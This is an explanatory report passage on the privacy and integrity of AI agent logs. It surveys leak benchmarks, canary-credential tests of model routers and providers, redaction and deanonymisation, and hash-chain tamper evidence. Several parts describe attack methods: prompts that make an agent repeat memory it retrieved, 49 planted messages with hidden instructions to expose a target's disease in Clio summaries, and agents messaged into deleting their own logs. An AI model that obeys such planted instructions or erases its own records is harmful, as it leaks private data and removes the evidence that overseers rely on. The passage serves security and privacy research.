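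Reasoning can also produce private information that no tool returned, like the guess about Anna Brandt's driving. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (2025) tested agents that could combine harmless-looking fragments from several tools into a sensitive conclusion. Turning on reasoning in four models reduced leaks in the final answers from 89.4 to 81.4 per cent of 1,000 cases. In some cases where the final answer did not leak the sensitive conclusion, it still appeared in the reasoning text.

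### Extraction from agent memory

An outsider who can't read the log may still be able to make the agent reveal the log's contents. If the clinic's agent keeps notes from earlier conversations, the software retrieves the notes most similar to each new message and puts them in the context window. In 2025, Wang and colleagues used an attack called MEXTRA to show that someone sending ordinary messages can get an agent to repeat the notes it has just retrieved.

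Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Channels, Not Just Storage*, generalise this to retrieved documents and tools. They describe an attack by three choices. The attacker asks specifically for the retrieved records, since a vague request for everything in the context often fails. The attacker also asks for them in a form that the system normally produces, such as a field in a tool call, and varies the wording so that each message retrieves different records. If U is the set of records the system selects for one message and V is the set the attacker can recover from what is visible, U measures exposure and V measures leakage. Over n messages, the attacker tries to make the combined set

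V₁ ∪ V₂ ∪ … ∪ Vₙ

as large as possible.

In the tests, attackers recovered nearly everything the agent retrieved from memory. They often recovered parts of retrieved documents, but not all of the text. Leakage through tools depended heavily on the model's provider and on which parts of the exchange the attacker could see. Counting only exact matches missed some leaks in which the agent paraphrased the private content. The clinic may therefore want to test memory first, especially if its agent keeps one patient's notes where another patient's message can retrieve them.

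Huang and colleagues assume that the attacker can't see internal logs. Someone who can see them doesn't need any of these techniques, because a full trace already lists every selected record.

### Is internal exposure a leak?

A fair objection to *AgentLeak* is that its largest figure, a rate of 68.8 per cent, doesn't measure leakage. When a coordinator sends Anna Brandt's full record to a second agent, both agents may run on the same server, under the same operator and with the same access rights, so nobody learns anything new. On this view, the rate mostly reflects a strict list of allowed fields.

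El Yagoubi and colleagues concede much of this. They say their benchmark mainly detects breaches of data minimisation, along with conditions that make a real breach more likely, and they don't claim every case is a breach of confidentiality. Minimisation is a legal duty under European data protection law, so unnecessary sharing may be unlawful even if no outsider sees the data. But that doesn't make it a breach of confidentiality, so "exposure rate" would be a better name for the 68.8 per cent figure.

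Their other reply is that systems log and store internal messages, so an infrastructure provider or an intruder may read them later. The strength of this reply depends on the operator. If the clinic discarded the messages after each run and recorded only metadata, the objection would largely succeed. But the clinic sends every trace to an outside company, including whatever its agents pass to one another. Whether this is a leak depends on who at that company may read the messages.

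Logs can also make a leak larger. When an agent puts too much in a reply, one recipient sees one patient's details. If the clinic handles 1,000 requests a month and the monitoring company keeps traces for 30 days, one stolen password could expose about 1,000 runs, including those in which the agent's reply disclosed nothing it shouldn't have.

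## How logs reach people who should not see them

An outsider can use a stolen password to read the clinic's traces, but traces often leak without one. An operator may leave the storage open to the internet. A company that relays the clinic's prompts to a model may log them, or an intruder in that company's systems may copy them. A provider may also keep text that the customer asked it not to keep.

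### Storage left open

In January 2025, researchers at Wiz, a cloud security company, found a database belonging to the Chinese AI company DeepSeek that anyone on the internet could open without a password. It held more than a million log entries, including users' chat messages and secret keys. DeepSeek closed it soon after Wiz contacted the company. Wiz did not show that anyone else had read the logs.

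Vyro AI, which makes the image generator ImagineArt, left a server open the same year. Cybernews' *Millions could be exposed as AI chatbots spill data* reports that the server exposed 116 gigabytes of live logs from three apps. It held only two to seven days of logs at a time, but search engines that list internet-connected devices had found it in mid-February, about two months before the researchers did. Anyone who copied the logs every few days could have collected far more than 116 gigabytes.

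The Vyro logs also contained bearer tokens, which an app sends in place of a password to show that a user has logged in. A stranger who copied a token could have taken over the account and read its full chat history, so deleting logs after a week would not have protected older conversations. The researchers raised this possibility but did not report a case of it.

In 2026, 302.ai, a platform that sells access to models from many companies, exposed 17.6 million files, including more than 144,000 chat logs. These figures count what outsiders could have taken and are not evidence of misuse. Finding out what anyone took requires access records for the storage, which an operator who failed to secure it may not have kept.

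Users sometimes publish their own logs by mistake. In August 2025, conversations with ChatGPT and Grok appeared in Google results because people had created links to share them and search engines had indexed the pages.

### Routers and resellers

Many developers reach models through a router, a service that accepts requests through a single connection. The router passes each request to an inference provider, a company that runs the model. The clinic's engineers might use a router to send difficult messages to a larger model than their own. Encryption protects a request as it travels between companies, but each company decrypts it on arrival and can read all of it.

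Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer* (2026) describes a study of 28 paid and 400 free routers. The researchers sent canary credentials, which are planted keys monitored for any use, through each router. Someone later used the keys for AWS, Amazon's cloud service, that had been sent through 17 of the free routers. In one case, someone emptied a cryptocurrency wallet whose key the researchers had planted.

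The same researchers set up poorly secured relay servers to see who would use them. Strangers found the servers and built them into working routes. The servers then carried 440 sessions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and those sessions exposed 99 credentials. The developers probably didn't know their work was passing through these machines, because a customer usually chooses only the first router and can't see the rest of the path.

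### The Dragos experiment

In a much larger test between July and November 2026, a team led by HD Moore at the security company Dragos sent about two million prompts to widely used AI services. Each prompt contained its own planted link or credential, and the team waited to see who would use them. In *Three breaches, endless leaks*, Moore (2026) reports break-ins at three providers, theft of prompts and ignored privacy settings.

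KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* explains that the planted AWS keys were real keys to empty accounts that recorded every attempt to use them. For each attempt, Dragos could look up the prompt that had carried the key, along with the model, router and privacy setting.

This works because the team sent each secret only once. Suppose they send a key through router A to provider B. If someone later tries the key, it must have leaked somewhere along that route, assuming that Dragos's own records are secure. If the team had sent the same key to five providers, any of them could have been the source. Someone is very unlikely to guess a key by chance. If each secret contained 16 random hexadecimal digits, there would be 16¹⁶ (about 1.8 × 10¹⁹) possibilities, and a random guess would match one of the two million planted secrets about once in nine trillion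 tries.

The secret identifies the route but not which company on it lost the data. The team could narrow this down by comparing routes. If secrets sent through router A to provider B come back, while those sent through A to provider C don't, the team would have reason to suspect B.

That comparison requires knowing which companies are on each route, so the team also mapped the routes. Each request contained the address of an image on a Dragos server, and any system that fetched the image revealed its internet address. The team also sent slightly malformed requests. Each router wrapped the next system's error message inside its own, so the reply showed the chain of systems. Dragos traced about two thousand routes, and several hundred included a system it could not identify.

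Some leaks required no break-in. Sellers on an open inference marketplace offered models at the lowest price, switched on request logging and collected the prompts that came through. They used standard logging features and did not have to bypass any controls, according to Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof*. One person on a home broadband line in France took the passwords from two prompts and tried them by hand on the machines they appeared to unlock.

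Users who avoided the marketplace could still have their traffic sent to its sellers. Dragos found a router that was forwarding some of its traffic to the marketplace without disclosing this. The router's operator later told Dragos that the forwarding had stopped.

### Break-ins at hosting providers

Dragos also found attackers stealing data from three hosting providers, none of which knew until Dragos told them. The earliest theft dated from mid-July. In the largest, attackers stole every request that Dragos sent to one provider during a few short periods in late October. They took a couple of hundred AWS keys, each of which Dragos had sent in only one request.

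Some of the stolen keys came from requests that the provider had rejected before any model ran. Dragos infers that the attacker was copying requests as they entered the provider's network. That is plausible, but the keys could also have come from a log of incoming requests that included rejected ones. Nobody has publicly confirmed the cause.

The attacker tested some of the keys within hours, then listed the files in the accounts, searched them for more passwords and tried to add new users to keep access. This involved tens of thousands of calls to AWS. Secrets from two of the providers also turned up on the same rented server, so the same attacker had probably broken into both.

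The experiment shows deliberate misuse of the planted credentials. Some legitimate security scanners test the keys they find so that they can warn the owners, so a login attempt alone would have been weaker evidence, but a scanner has no reason to add users to the account. The experiment can't show directly what happened to real customers' data, because Dragos could monitor only its own secrets. But the test prompts travelled alongside ordinary requests, and Cybernews reports that the attackers almost certainly copied those too. An attacker would have had no obvious way to steal only the planted requests.

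ENTER.CO's *OpenRouter expulsa a tres proveedores de IA por filtrar prompts y claves* summarises incidents that several providers have since described. Phala said that an attacker had compromised a server handling requests for a DeepSeek model on 21 and 22 October, possibly until 8 November. At Together AI, an AI coding agent exposed a credential for a code repository, which allowed an outsider to download stored samples of prompts from June and July. Together AI could have prevented this leak by not storing the prompts, but deleting prompts after answering them does not stop someone from copying them as they arrive.

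### Zero data retention in practice

Providers commonly keep prompts for days or months to investigate abuse, fix faults or train new models. Under zero data retention, a provider promises not to store prompts and responses after answering, although a court order may override that promise. Customers often ask for zero data retention through a setting in each request.

In two of the three break-ins, some of the stolen requests were marked for zero data retention. The providers may still have kept their promise, because an intruder can copy a request that the provider never stores.

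Dragos found better evidence of unwanted storage at a Chinese AI company that it did not initially name. Between July and October, the company's systems opened the planted links from more than half of the prompts sent to its models. For requests marked for zero data retention or no data collection, the share was about two-thirds. BOL News' *Chinese AI firm MiniMax faces data security concerns*, which retells a Reuters report, identifies the company as MiniMax.

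The links were typically opened two or three days later, from an internet connection in Singapore. Dragos saw this when requests passed through MiniMax's cloud services, but not when other companies ran MiniMax's models independently. This suggests that the cause lies in MiniMax's cloud rather than in the models.

MiniMax said a security system had collected and stored web links from messages that reached it through other providers, and had automatically opened some of the links to check for threats. The company said it had not kept full conversations, had deleted the stored links and had stopped the practice.

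The delay before a link is opened largely determines how strongly it indicates storage. Software can open a link within a second while it is still handling the request, without storing anything. If the link is opened three days later, some system must have kept it for that long, though not necessarily the rest of the prompt. MiniMax's explanation is consistent with this pattern, but it also confirms that part of the prompt was kept after the request ended. This matters because a link may contain a person's name or give anyone who has it access to a private document.

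Twenty-four days after Dragos sent the prompt containing one of the links, someone posted that link in a chat on Feishu, a workplace messaging app. Within two minutes, three desktop computers and three phones in Beijing and Shanghai had opened it. An automatic scanner does not explain this. Dragos had given the provider only the first eight characters of the link, so the rest must have come from a stored copy.

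KBY Technologies concludes that the person had a copy of the full prompt, but a stored list of links would have been enough. The people in the chat may have been investigating Dragos's complaint. Either way, employees or others with access could look up material from a request more than three weeks old. MiniMax's public statement did not address the incident.

Many of the affected customers may not have known that their prompts were going to MiniMax. Atlas Cloud, an American provider, had forwarded requests to MiniMax's data centres in Singapore, which it chose so that customers' data would not be processed in China. It has stopped forwarding them and told users of three MiniMax models to treat any confidential information they sent as potentially exposed. Novita said that a routing mistake had sent some requests to MiniMax between 28 May and 11 November. Cybernews quotes Moore as explaining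 that a privacy flag "only binds the first hop". The first company may delete its copy on time, but it may already have sent another copy to a company that keeps it.

OpenRouter, a large router service, responded on 22 November. In *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026), the company said it had removed three providers, notified all potentially affected customers and withdrawn zero-data-retention status from 125 endpoints (the connections providers offer for particular models). Some of these withdrawals were precautionary, so the total does not show how many promises were broken. OpenRouter said the findings showed no breach of its own systems. It is adapting Dragos's method for continuous use and checking whether providers forward requests to third parties.

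ENTER.CO names Together AI, Phala and Novita as the three removed providers. OpenRouter's announcement only links to their incident notices, and *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) reports that OpenRouter had still not named the three as of 1 December. Dragos has not named the three providers where it found break-ins either, so those may not be the same companies as the removed providers.

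### How common are these leaks?

Dragos's results show that leaks happen, but they can't show how common leaks are, because someone can read a prompt without using the secret in it. If a share r of prompts reaches someone who shouldn't have them, and such a reader uses the secret with probability u, the experiment will detect a share

r × u

of the prompts. Suppose that 10 secrets in 1,000 come back. If every unauthorised reader uses what they find, 1 per cent of prompts leaked. If only one reader in 20 does, the true figure is 20 per cent. The experiment does not reveal u, and u probably differs between kinds of data. An AWS key is an obvious thing for a thief to try, whereas someone who reads about Anna Brandt's epilepsy has nothing to log in to and may never set off an alarm.

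The number of stolen keys is also a poor measure of the number of incidents. The couple of hundred keys from late October came from one provider and are evidence of one break-in. If Dragos had sent that provider twice as many prompts in the same periods, it would presumably have lost twice as many keys. The two million prompts were also not a random sample of what customers send. A company that buys directly from one large provider faces different risks from one that lets a router pick the cheapest provider.

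The earlier router study comes closer to measuring a rate, since it found that planted AWS keys were used at 17 of the 400 free routers it tested, or 4.25 per cent. This is a minimum for those routers, because other operators may have read the keys without using them. The figure also counts each router equally, regardless of how many customers it has.

The clinic could test its suppliers by inventing a patient with a long, random email address used nowhere else and booking her appointments through the agent. A phone number would work less well because a telemarketer might dial it by chance. Any message to that address from outside the clinic would be strong evidence of a leak, but an empty inbox would not rule one out. Dragos also recommends filtering passwords and keys out of prompts, which would protect the clinic's accounts but leave its patients' diagnoses in the text.

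## Redaction, anonymisation and other ways to keep logs private

The surest way to keep Anna Brandt's diagnosis out of a stolen log is never to log it, which also means it needs no further protection there. If the engineers need the content, software can mask private details before storing it, because details masked even a day later may survive in a backup. The clinic can then restrict access to what remains, encrypt it and delete it on a schedule.

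| Protection | Whom it stops | Whom it does not stop |
|---|---|---|
| Not recording content | Anyone who reads the log | Anyone who copies the message on its way to the model |
| Masking before storage | Anyone who reads the log, as far as the software catches the details | A reader who recognises the patient from what is left |
| Restricting access | Staff with no reason to look | Staff with permission, and intruders who have their passwords |
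| Encrypting storage | A thief who takes a disk or backup without the key | Anyone who reads through the normal software |
| Deleting on schedule | An intruder who arrives after the deletion | An intruder who is already copying the log |

Storage encryption scrambles data on its way to the disk and unscrambles it when an authorised user requests it. A technician at the monitoring company and an intruder who logs in with the technician's password therefore both see ordinary text. A database open to the internet, like DeepSeek's, would also return readable entries even if its disk were encrypted.

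The clinic would get more protection from encrypting the content before sending it and keeping the key. The monitoring company could still show which step failed and how long it took, but it couldn't read or search the messages. If a technician needed the text of a particular run, the clinic could decrypt only that run. Deleting logs reduces how much an intruder can find, although legal duties to keep records may limit how soon the clinic can delete them.

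### How software finds private details

Masking depends on software that can find the private details. Exact matching looks for strings listed in advance, such as a patient's phone number. Pattern matching looks for a format, such as the groups of three, two and four digits in a US social security number. Named-entity recognition uses a model trained to label the names of people, places and organisations in a sentence. A language model acting as a judge checks whether a whole passage discloses a private fact, however it is worded.

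El Yagoubi and colleagues compared these methods on 1,000 labelled passages from agent traces when they built the AgentLeak benchmark.

| Method | Share of leaks found | Share of clean passages wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Exact matching | 8% | 0% |
| Exact matching, patterns and named entities | 18% | 0.2% |
| Model judge alone | 92.6% | 6.2% |

The gap is so wide because agents seldom copy private data word for word. Paraphrases made up 82 per cent of the leaks the team detected. A model would write that a patient "is being treated for diabetes" instead of giving the diagnosis code, or that a balance was above $50,000 instead of the exact amount. A search for the code for epilepsy would likewise miss a note that Anna Brandt shouldn't drive after what happened in May.

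The 8 per cent figure is probably too low for the clinic, which can search for its patients' real names and numbers. The exact-matching test looked only for unusual marker strings that the team had planted in the records. The judge's false-alarm rate is also uncertain. Elsewhere the paper gives it as 4.8 per cent, and gives the same figure for all three methods combined. If a flag from any method counts, the combined rate can't be lower than the judge's own.

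Even a false-alarm rate of 6.2 per cent produces many false alarms when most passages are clean. Suppose the clinic's agent writes 10,000 passages a month and 1,000 of them contain private details that should be removed. The judge would find 926 of those and miss 74. It would also flag 558 of the 9,000 clean passages, so more than a third of the flagged passages would be harmless text that an engineer might need. The judge also has to read every passage, so a judge run by an outside company creates another place for the data to leak. El Yagoubi and colleagues used a model with 7 billion parameters, small enough for the clinic to run on its own machine.

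### Filtering every channel

A detector can catch leaks only in the channels it checks. In the scenarios that El Yagoubi and colleagues chose for testing defences, a filter on the final output cut leaks there from 48 to 1 per cent. Leaks in messages between agents and in shared memory, which the filter didn't check, stayed at 31 per cent. Instructing the agents to protect privacy reduced output leaks to 19 per cent but internal leaks only to 29 per cent.

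The team then built a filter for the internal channels that masked every private field the task didn't need. In 120 scenarios, internal leakage fell from 31.5 to 2.4 per cent, and the agents' success rate fell from 78.6 to 73.9 per cent. Given the size of the test, the drop in success could plausibly be from 1.2 to 8.2 points. Most of it was in tasks where one agent legitimately needed data from another. In 50 other scenarios, where agents could share no sensitive data, success dropped to between 35 and 65 per cent.

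This test didn't cover logs. A log that copies the filtered messages would contain less private data, but the agent's reasoning and the raw results from its tools would still be logged unfiltered. The filter also relied on a list of permitted fields for each task, and the clinic would have to write one for every kind of request its agent handles.

Later work has only partly extended this filtering. *MAS-Guard* (2026) tests its guards on four of AgentLeak's seven channels and leaves out shared memory, logs and files that agents create. *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (Ogundoyin and Ikram, 2026) monitors all seven in 485 scenarios. Its filter, RECONS, detects a private value, checks whether the recipient is allowed to have it, and changes it if not. It might replace a name with a consistent pseudonym, or an account number with an encrypted one in the same format, so that the receiving software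 still works.

Without a filter, private values reached someone unauthorised in 96.7 per cent of cases. RECONS, which checks the recipient, cut this to 29.25 per cent. Redacting everything the detector found did slightly better, at 28.3 per cent, but let through only 20.5 per cent of the disclosures that the recipients were entitled to, compared with 94.1 per cent under RECONS. Checking the recipient therefore preserved useful data with almost no loss of privacy. The main weakness, which this check couldn't fix, was that the detector missed some private values. These made up 95.5 per cent of the remaining leaks.

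This approach is hard to apply to logs. Of the seven channels, only messages between agents and reads from shared memory identify a recipient. When the clinic's software writes a log entry, the clinic can't know which technician will open it next month. It would have to mask the entry for the least trusted person who might read it, or keep the full version somewhere else.

### When is a log anonymous?

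The clinic might hope that removing every name and number would make its logs anonymous and so take them outside European data protection law. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft from the European Data Protection Board, set a higher standard. As with a model's weights, the chance of identifying someone must be insignificant, though it need not be zero. Data safely counts as anonymous if it passes three tests:

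1. No record contains a combination of details unique to one person.
2. Nobody can link a record to information about the same person held elsewhere.
3. Nobody can draw a specific, meaningful conclusion about an individual from the data.

Data that fails a test needs closer analysis and may still be anonymous. The third test excludes conclusions that anyone could draw from the general population, which is consistent with McSherry's argument about the warfarin model. The Board suggests repeating the inference without the person's record to see whether it still works. The draft was open for comment until 30 October 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026).

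Masking Anna Brandt's name, birth date and phone number still leaves a trace describing a patient who had a seizure in May, has a custody hearing on Tuesday and needs an appointment when the buses run. Her husband's lawyer would recognise her at once. The Board includes partners, neighbours, rogue employees and cybercriminals among the people whose knowledge and access may count when assessing whether someone is identifiable. A contract that forbids re-identification is not equivalent to a legal ban, and the Board would accept it only as a supplement to technical measures.

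Whether data is anonymous can also depend on who holds it. If a hospital sends records to an independent research institute that has no realistic means of identifying the patients, the records could be anonymous for the institute. The monitoring company, however, handles the traces on the clinic's behalf, so the Board would assess them from the clinic's perspective. As long as the clinic can tell whose trace it is, the masked version remains personal data at the monitoring company too.

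### Identifying people from redacted text

Better search tools can also make it easier to identify people in anonymised text. In December 2025, Anthropic published 1,250 interviews in which professionals described how they used AI, with some identifying details removed. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, used a language model to pick out 24 of the 125 interviews with scientists as mentioning published work. An agent with web search then looked for publications that matched each description. Li checked its most confident answers by hand and accepted six. Some of these identified one person through a dissertation, while others narrowed the search to a paper's co-authors.

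Each attempt cost less than $0.50 and took about four minutes. Anthropic replied that participants had consented to the release of their raw transcripts, and called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". This answers the complaint about consent if the participants understood what they were agreeing to, but Anthropic also concedes by it that nobody should rely on this kind of redaction for anonymity.

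*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to identify the scientists in 33 of the interviews using an AI agent. The agent named 11 people, and the researchers judged nine of the names correct. Nobody could confirm the matches without a list of participants, so the researchers also tested the agent on 338 users of the Hacker News forum who had linked their LinkedIn profiles. They removed direct identifiers from summaries of the users' posts, and the agent then searched for each person. It named 226 correctly and 25 wrongly. These users were probably easier to find than most, since they had made no effort to hide.

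In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) later examined all 1,250 interviews and found 43 matches that survived repeated checks (3.4 per cent of the interviews). To measure success against known answers, they had a model write 822 fictional interviews based on real people who had described themselves publicly on Reddit. The five best attackers identified about 48 per cent of them. Without web search, three open-weight models identified between 15 and 28 per cent from what they had learned in training.

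They then tested ways of editing the text on 143 of these interviews, each already cracked by at least one of 12 attackers.

| Change to the interviews | Characters changed | Average success of the attackers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 75.1% |
| Named entities masked | 0.42% | 62.0% |
| Named entities masked, then text paraphrased | 1.50% | 45.9% |
| Passages picked by a specially trained model removed | 2.64% | 35.1% |
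| True details replaced with plausible false ones | 0.85% | 34.2% |

After entity masking, at least one attacker still identified the person in 85.3 per cent of the interviews. Masking tools look for names, but a job, a project and a span of years can identify someone without a name. False details protected people better, stopping every attacker in 44 of the 143 cases. Some reasoning models detected the contradictions and treated them as transcription errors. False details would also ruin a log as evidence of what the agent did.

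Wen and Li also instructed the attacking models not to identify anyone, which cut average success to 21.6 per cent. But an attacker who writes the instructions can leave that one out. Of the answers that withheld the name, 37 per cent came from runs in which the model had already retrieved it, so the name would be in that agent's log.

The 85.3 per cent figure doesn't apply to the clinic's patients. Wen and Li chose interviews already known to be vulnerable and people with public web pages, and most patients have never published anything about their seizures. The 3.4 per cent figure from real interviews is a better guide to what a stranger can do with a search engine. A relative or colleague already has the background knowledge and may not need to search.

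### Summaries in place of conversations

Often an operator wants to know what people use an agent for and doesn't need any particular conversation. *Clio* (2024) presents Anthropic's tool for this purpose, which the company now calls Anthropic Insights. As Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026), in *CLIOPATRA*, explain, it works in four main steps:

1. A small language model answers a question about each conversation, such as what the user wanted, and tries to leave out personal details.
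2. The software converts each answer to an embedding, groups similar answers into clusters, and drops clusters with too few conversations or users.
3. A larger model writes a title and a two-sentence summary of each cluster from a sample of the answers.
4. Another model grades the summaries for privacy, so that the tool can reject those that identify someone.

Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data* says that Clio gives employees no access to raw conversations and reports only broad patterns. *Clio* reports that in the original tests the tool recovered the topics of a test collection with 94 per cent accuracy, and that an audit of 5,000 conversations found no private data in the final clusters. In 2026, three outside research groups received summaries from about 250,000 conversations each, according to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how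 people use Claude* (2026). Privacy specialists at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the results and failed, according to Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026).

Annamalai and colleagues attacked a local copy of the tool by planting conversations in its data. Suppose the minimum cluster size is 50 and the attacker knows the target's age, sex and one symptom. The attacker sends 49 identical messages that resemble the target's conversation and contain hidden instructions to repeat any disease mentioned in the cluster. The tool drops these messages if they are alone in the cluster. If the target's conversation joins them, the cluster reaches 50 and the tool publishes a summary, which may name the disease. The attacker can therefore use the minimum size, which is meant to hide individuals, to detect the target's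 conversation.

The targets were invented medical conversations mixed into 1,000 real chats. When the copy ran on Claude models, the attack found the right disease for 39 per cent of targets. Guessing from the known facts was right for 22 per cent. A more cautious version of the attack, which answered only when a summary named a disease, gave an answer for 17 per cent of targets and was always right. When the copy ran on Qwen models, which Anthropic hadn't designed the prompts for, this version answered for 65 per cent and was nearly always right. With 100,000 chats, the cautious attack on Claude models extracted the disease for 2 per cent of targets, though the attacker knew five symptoms in that test. These experiments left out the final privacy grading, which the team tested separately and found unreliable.

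Anthropic considers such an attack possible but impractical. It publishes the sampling period only after a study, so an attacker wouldn't know when to plant messages, and random sampling from its enormous traffic would pick up few of them. Staff also review every cluster before release. Annamalai and colleagues reply that an outside researcher, or an acquaintance of one, could know the study's design, and that the Imperial audit didn't test for planted conversations. Anthropic's argument is persuasive for its own service, where an attacker might need millions of messages. It wouldn't hold for the clinic if the clinic ran the same tool on all 1,000 of its monthly requests, because any patient could send 49 messages.

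*Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), a Google system, replaces these layers of precaution with differential privacy. It uses a private clustering method to group the conversations. For each cluster, it counts keywords, adds random noise to the counts and selects keywords from the noisy totals. A language model then writes the summary from those keywords. Kairouz worked on both Urania and the attack on Clio.

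Noise defeats the 49-message attack because a cluster near the threshold may appear or disappear whether or not the target's conversation is in it. Hidden instructions to repeat her disease wouldn't work either, because the model that writes the summary never reads her conversation.

*How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026), a Google study of how people use image generators, relies on Urania and explains that Urania's protection doesn't require a model to redact perfectly. Its further claim that summaries will not contain personal data even if the keywords do is too strong, because the guarantee covers single records, and a name that occurs in hundreds of conversations could still appear despite the noise.

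Other systems now offer similar guarantees, and *SHIP* (2026) compares five such methods. Like private training, they work best with a lot of data, and the noise would obscure a group as small as the dozen patients who asked the clinic about epilepsy reviews last month. Engineers who need to know why the agent cancelled a particular patient's biopsy also need the trace itself, because no summary would show the reason.

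## Tampering with logs, and the conflict between keeping and deleting records

If the clinic's agent cancels a biopsy by mistake, its trace may be the only evidence of what it read and did, and the clinic needs to know that nobody has changed that trace since. AlSayyad and colleagues designed their logging framework partly for forensic analysis. It only adds entries to a log file, but another program or a person with write access can still edit the file afterwards. In *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) found that someone could get three of the four agents they tested to delete the contents of their own logs by messaging them.

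### How a hash chain exposes an edit

The standard remedy is a hash chain. A hash is a fingerprint of a text that stays the same unless the text changes. The widely used SHA-256 function produces a 64-character hash, and finding a second text with the same hash is meant to be infeasible. The chain works as follows.

1. The software starts from a fixed value, h₀.
2. When entry eₙ arrives, the software joins it to the previous hash and hashes the two together: hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁ ‖ eₙ).
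3. It stores the entry with its own hash and the previous one.
4. To check the log, a verifier recalculates every hash from the start and reports the first that differs from the stored one.

Suppose someone at the clinic edits the log to make it look as though the patient asked for the cancellation. The hashes here are invented and shortened to four characters.

| Entry | Original text | Stored hash | Text after the edit | Recalculated hash |
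|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Patient asks to move her check-up | 7c1e | Unchanged | 7c1e |
| 2 | Agent cancels her biopsy | a94b | Patient asks to cancel her biopsy | d205 |
| 3 | Agent confirms a new time for the check-up | 3f60 | Unchanged | 58b7 |

Entry 3 was not edited, but its hash changes because the calculation now starts from d205 instead of a94b. In a longer log, every later hash would change too. To hide the edit, the culprit would have to recalculate all of them, which takes a computer very little time. The chain would then be consistent and end in 58b7, and only someone who had kept a copy of 3f60 elsewhere could tell that it was false.

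The system in *aiAuthZ* (2026), which approves or refuses agents' tool calls, therefore lets operators copy the latest hash to storage that nobody can overwrite. It also numbers the rows, so its checker can tell a missing row from an altered one.

These techniques long predate AI agents. *NovaFabric* (2026) traces hash chains to Haber and Stornetta, who used them to timestamp documents. Schneier and Kelsey later adapted them for a machine that an intruder might take over. In this kind of scheme, the software seals each entry with a secret key, then replaces the key with its hash and erases the old one. An intruder who seizes the machine gets only the current key and can't compute the earlier ones from it, so they can't forge entries from before the break-in. A trusted machine elsewhere keeps the first key, so it can check the whole log.

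### Proving that one entry belongs to the log

A simple chain is awkward for checking a single entry. Suppose the biopsy patient's lawyer has a trusted copy of the latest hash and wants proof that entry 2 belongs to a log of a million entries. The clinic would have to hand over every later entry so the lawyer could recalculate that hash, and most of those entries would concern other patients.

A hash tree, or Merkle tree, avoids this. The software hashes each entry separately, then hashes the results in pairs, then pairs those results, until a single hash remains, called the root. For four entries with hashes a, b, c and d, the root is

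H(H(a ‖ b) ‖ H(c ‖ d))

To prove that the third entry is in the log, the clinic supplies the entry and two hashes, d and H(a ‖ b). The lawyer hashes the entry to get c, combines it with d, combines the result with H(a ‖ b) and compares the final hash with a trusted copy of the root. Doubling the size of the log adds one hash to the proof. Since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576, a proof for a log of a million entries needs about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes with SHA-256.

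The lawyer does not see other patients' entries, but might be able to guess a short, predictable one and check the guess against its hash. The software can prevent this by adding a long random value, called a salt, to each entry before hashing it.

Crosby and Wallach showed that a tree can also provide a short proof that today's log contains all of yesterday's, unchanged. Certificate Transparency, a public record of the certificates that websites use to prove their identity, applies this idea across the internet.

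### Missing and false entries

Hashing exposes tampering but doesn't prevent it. If an intruder deletes the log, the clinic can't recover the entries from their hashes and will need a backup.

A chain also doesn't reveal when entries have been deleted from its end. The remaining entries still pass every check, and only an outside copy of the latest hash can show that the log was once longer. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a proposal for controlling robots that run on language models, points out that the interval between these copies determines how much recent history someone could remove without immediate detection. If the clinic sends its latest hash to an outside service every midnight, a person who edits the log at five in the afternoon can rewrite that day's runs, about 33 at 1,000 requests a month. For high-risk uses, the proposal suggests copying the hash after every privileged action.

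The outside copy protects against the operator only if the operator can't change it. As *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) observes, an organisation that runs its own append-only log still has to be trusted. The clinic and its monitoring company could each keep the latest hash, so neither could rewrite the log alone. They could still rewrite it together, which is a reason to use an independent timestamping service.

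Hashing a log does not verify that its entries are true. If the agent's software falsely records that the patient asked for the cancellation, the hash chain preserves the false entry. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) cites an experiment with 28 planted omissions and fabrications. A hash chain over the log kept by the agent's own software flagged none of them, while a log kept outside that software flagged all 28. The hash chain's failure was predictable, because an action that never enters the log changes none of its hashes. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which describes a recorder with encrypted entries, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals.

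The experiment does show the value of a second record. If the clinic's calendar kept its own history of changes, for example, the clinic could see that the agent's account cancelled the biopsy at 14:03, even if the trace omitted it. The calendar would not record why the agent cancelled the appointment.

### Duties to delete and duties to keep

Besides data minimisation, European data protection law requires the clinic to keep personal data no longer than necessary, and in many cases to erase it when a patient asks. Both duties conflict with the use of a hash chain. If the clinic deletes Anna Brandt's entries at her request, the check fails at that point, just as it would if an employee had deleted them to hide a mistake. But the right to erasure has exceptions, including for records that another law requires the clinic to keep and records needed for a legal claim.

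The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, to help people identify risks and monitor how the systems work (European Commission, *Article 12*). Organisations that use these systems must keep any logs they control for an appropriate period of at least six months (European Commission, *Article 26*). Article 19 puts a similar duty on providers.

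None of these duties applies yet. They were due to begin for many high-risk systems in August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as sorting emergency patients by urgency, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. A system on the market by then will generally be exempt unless its design changes significantly. The clinic's agent is probably not high-risk while it only books appointments, but it might become high-risk if it began deciding which emergencies to treat first.

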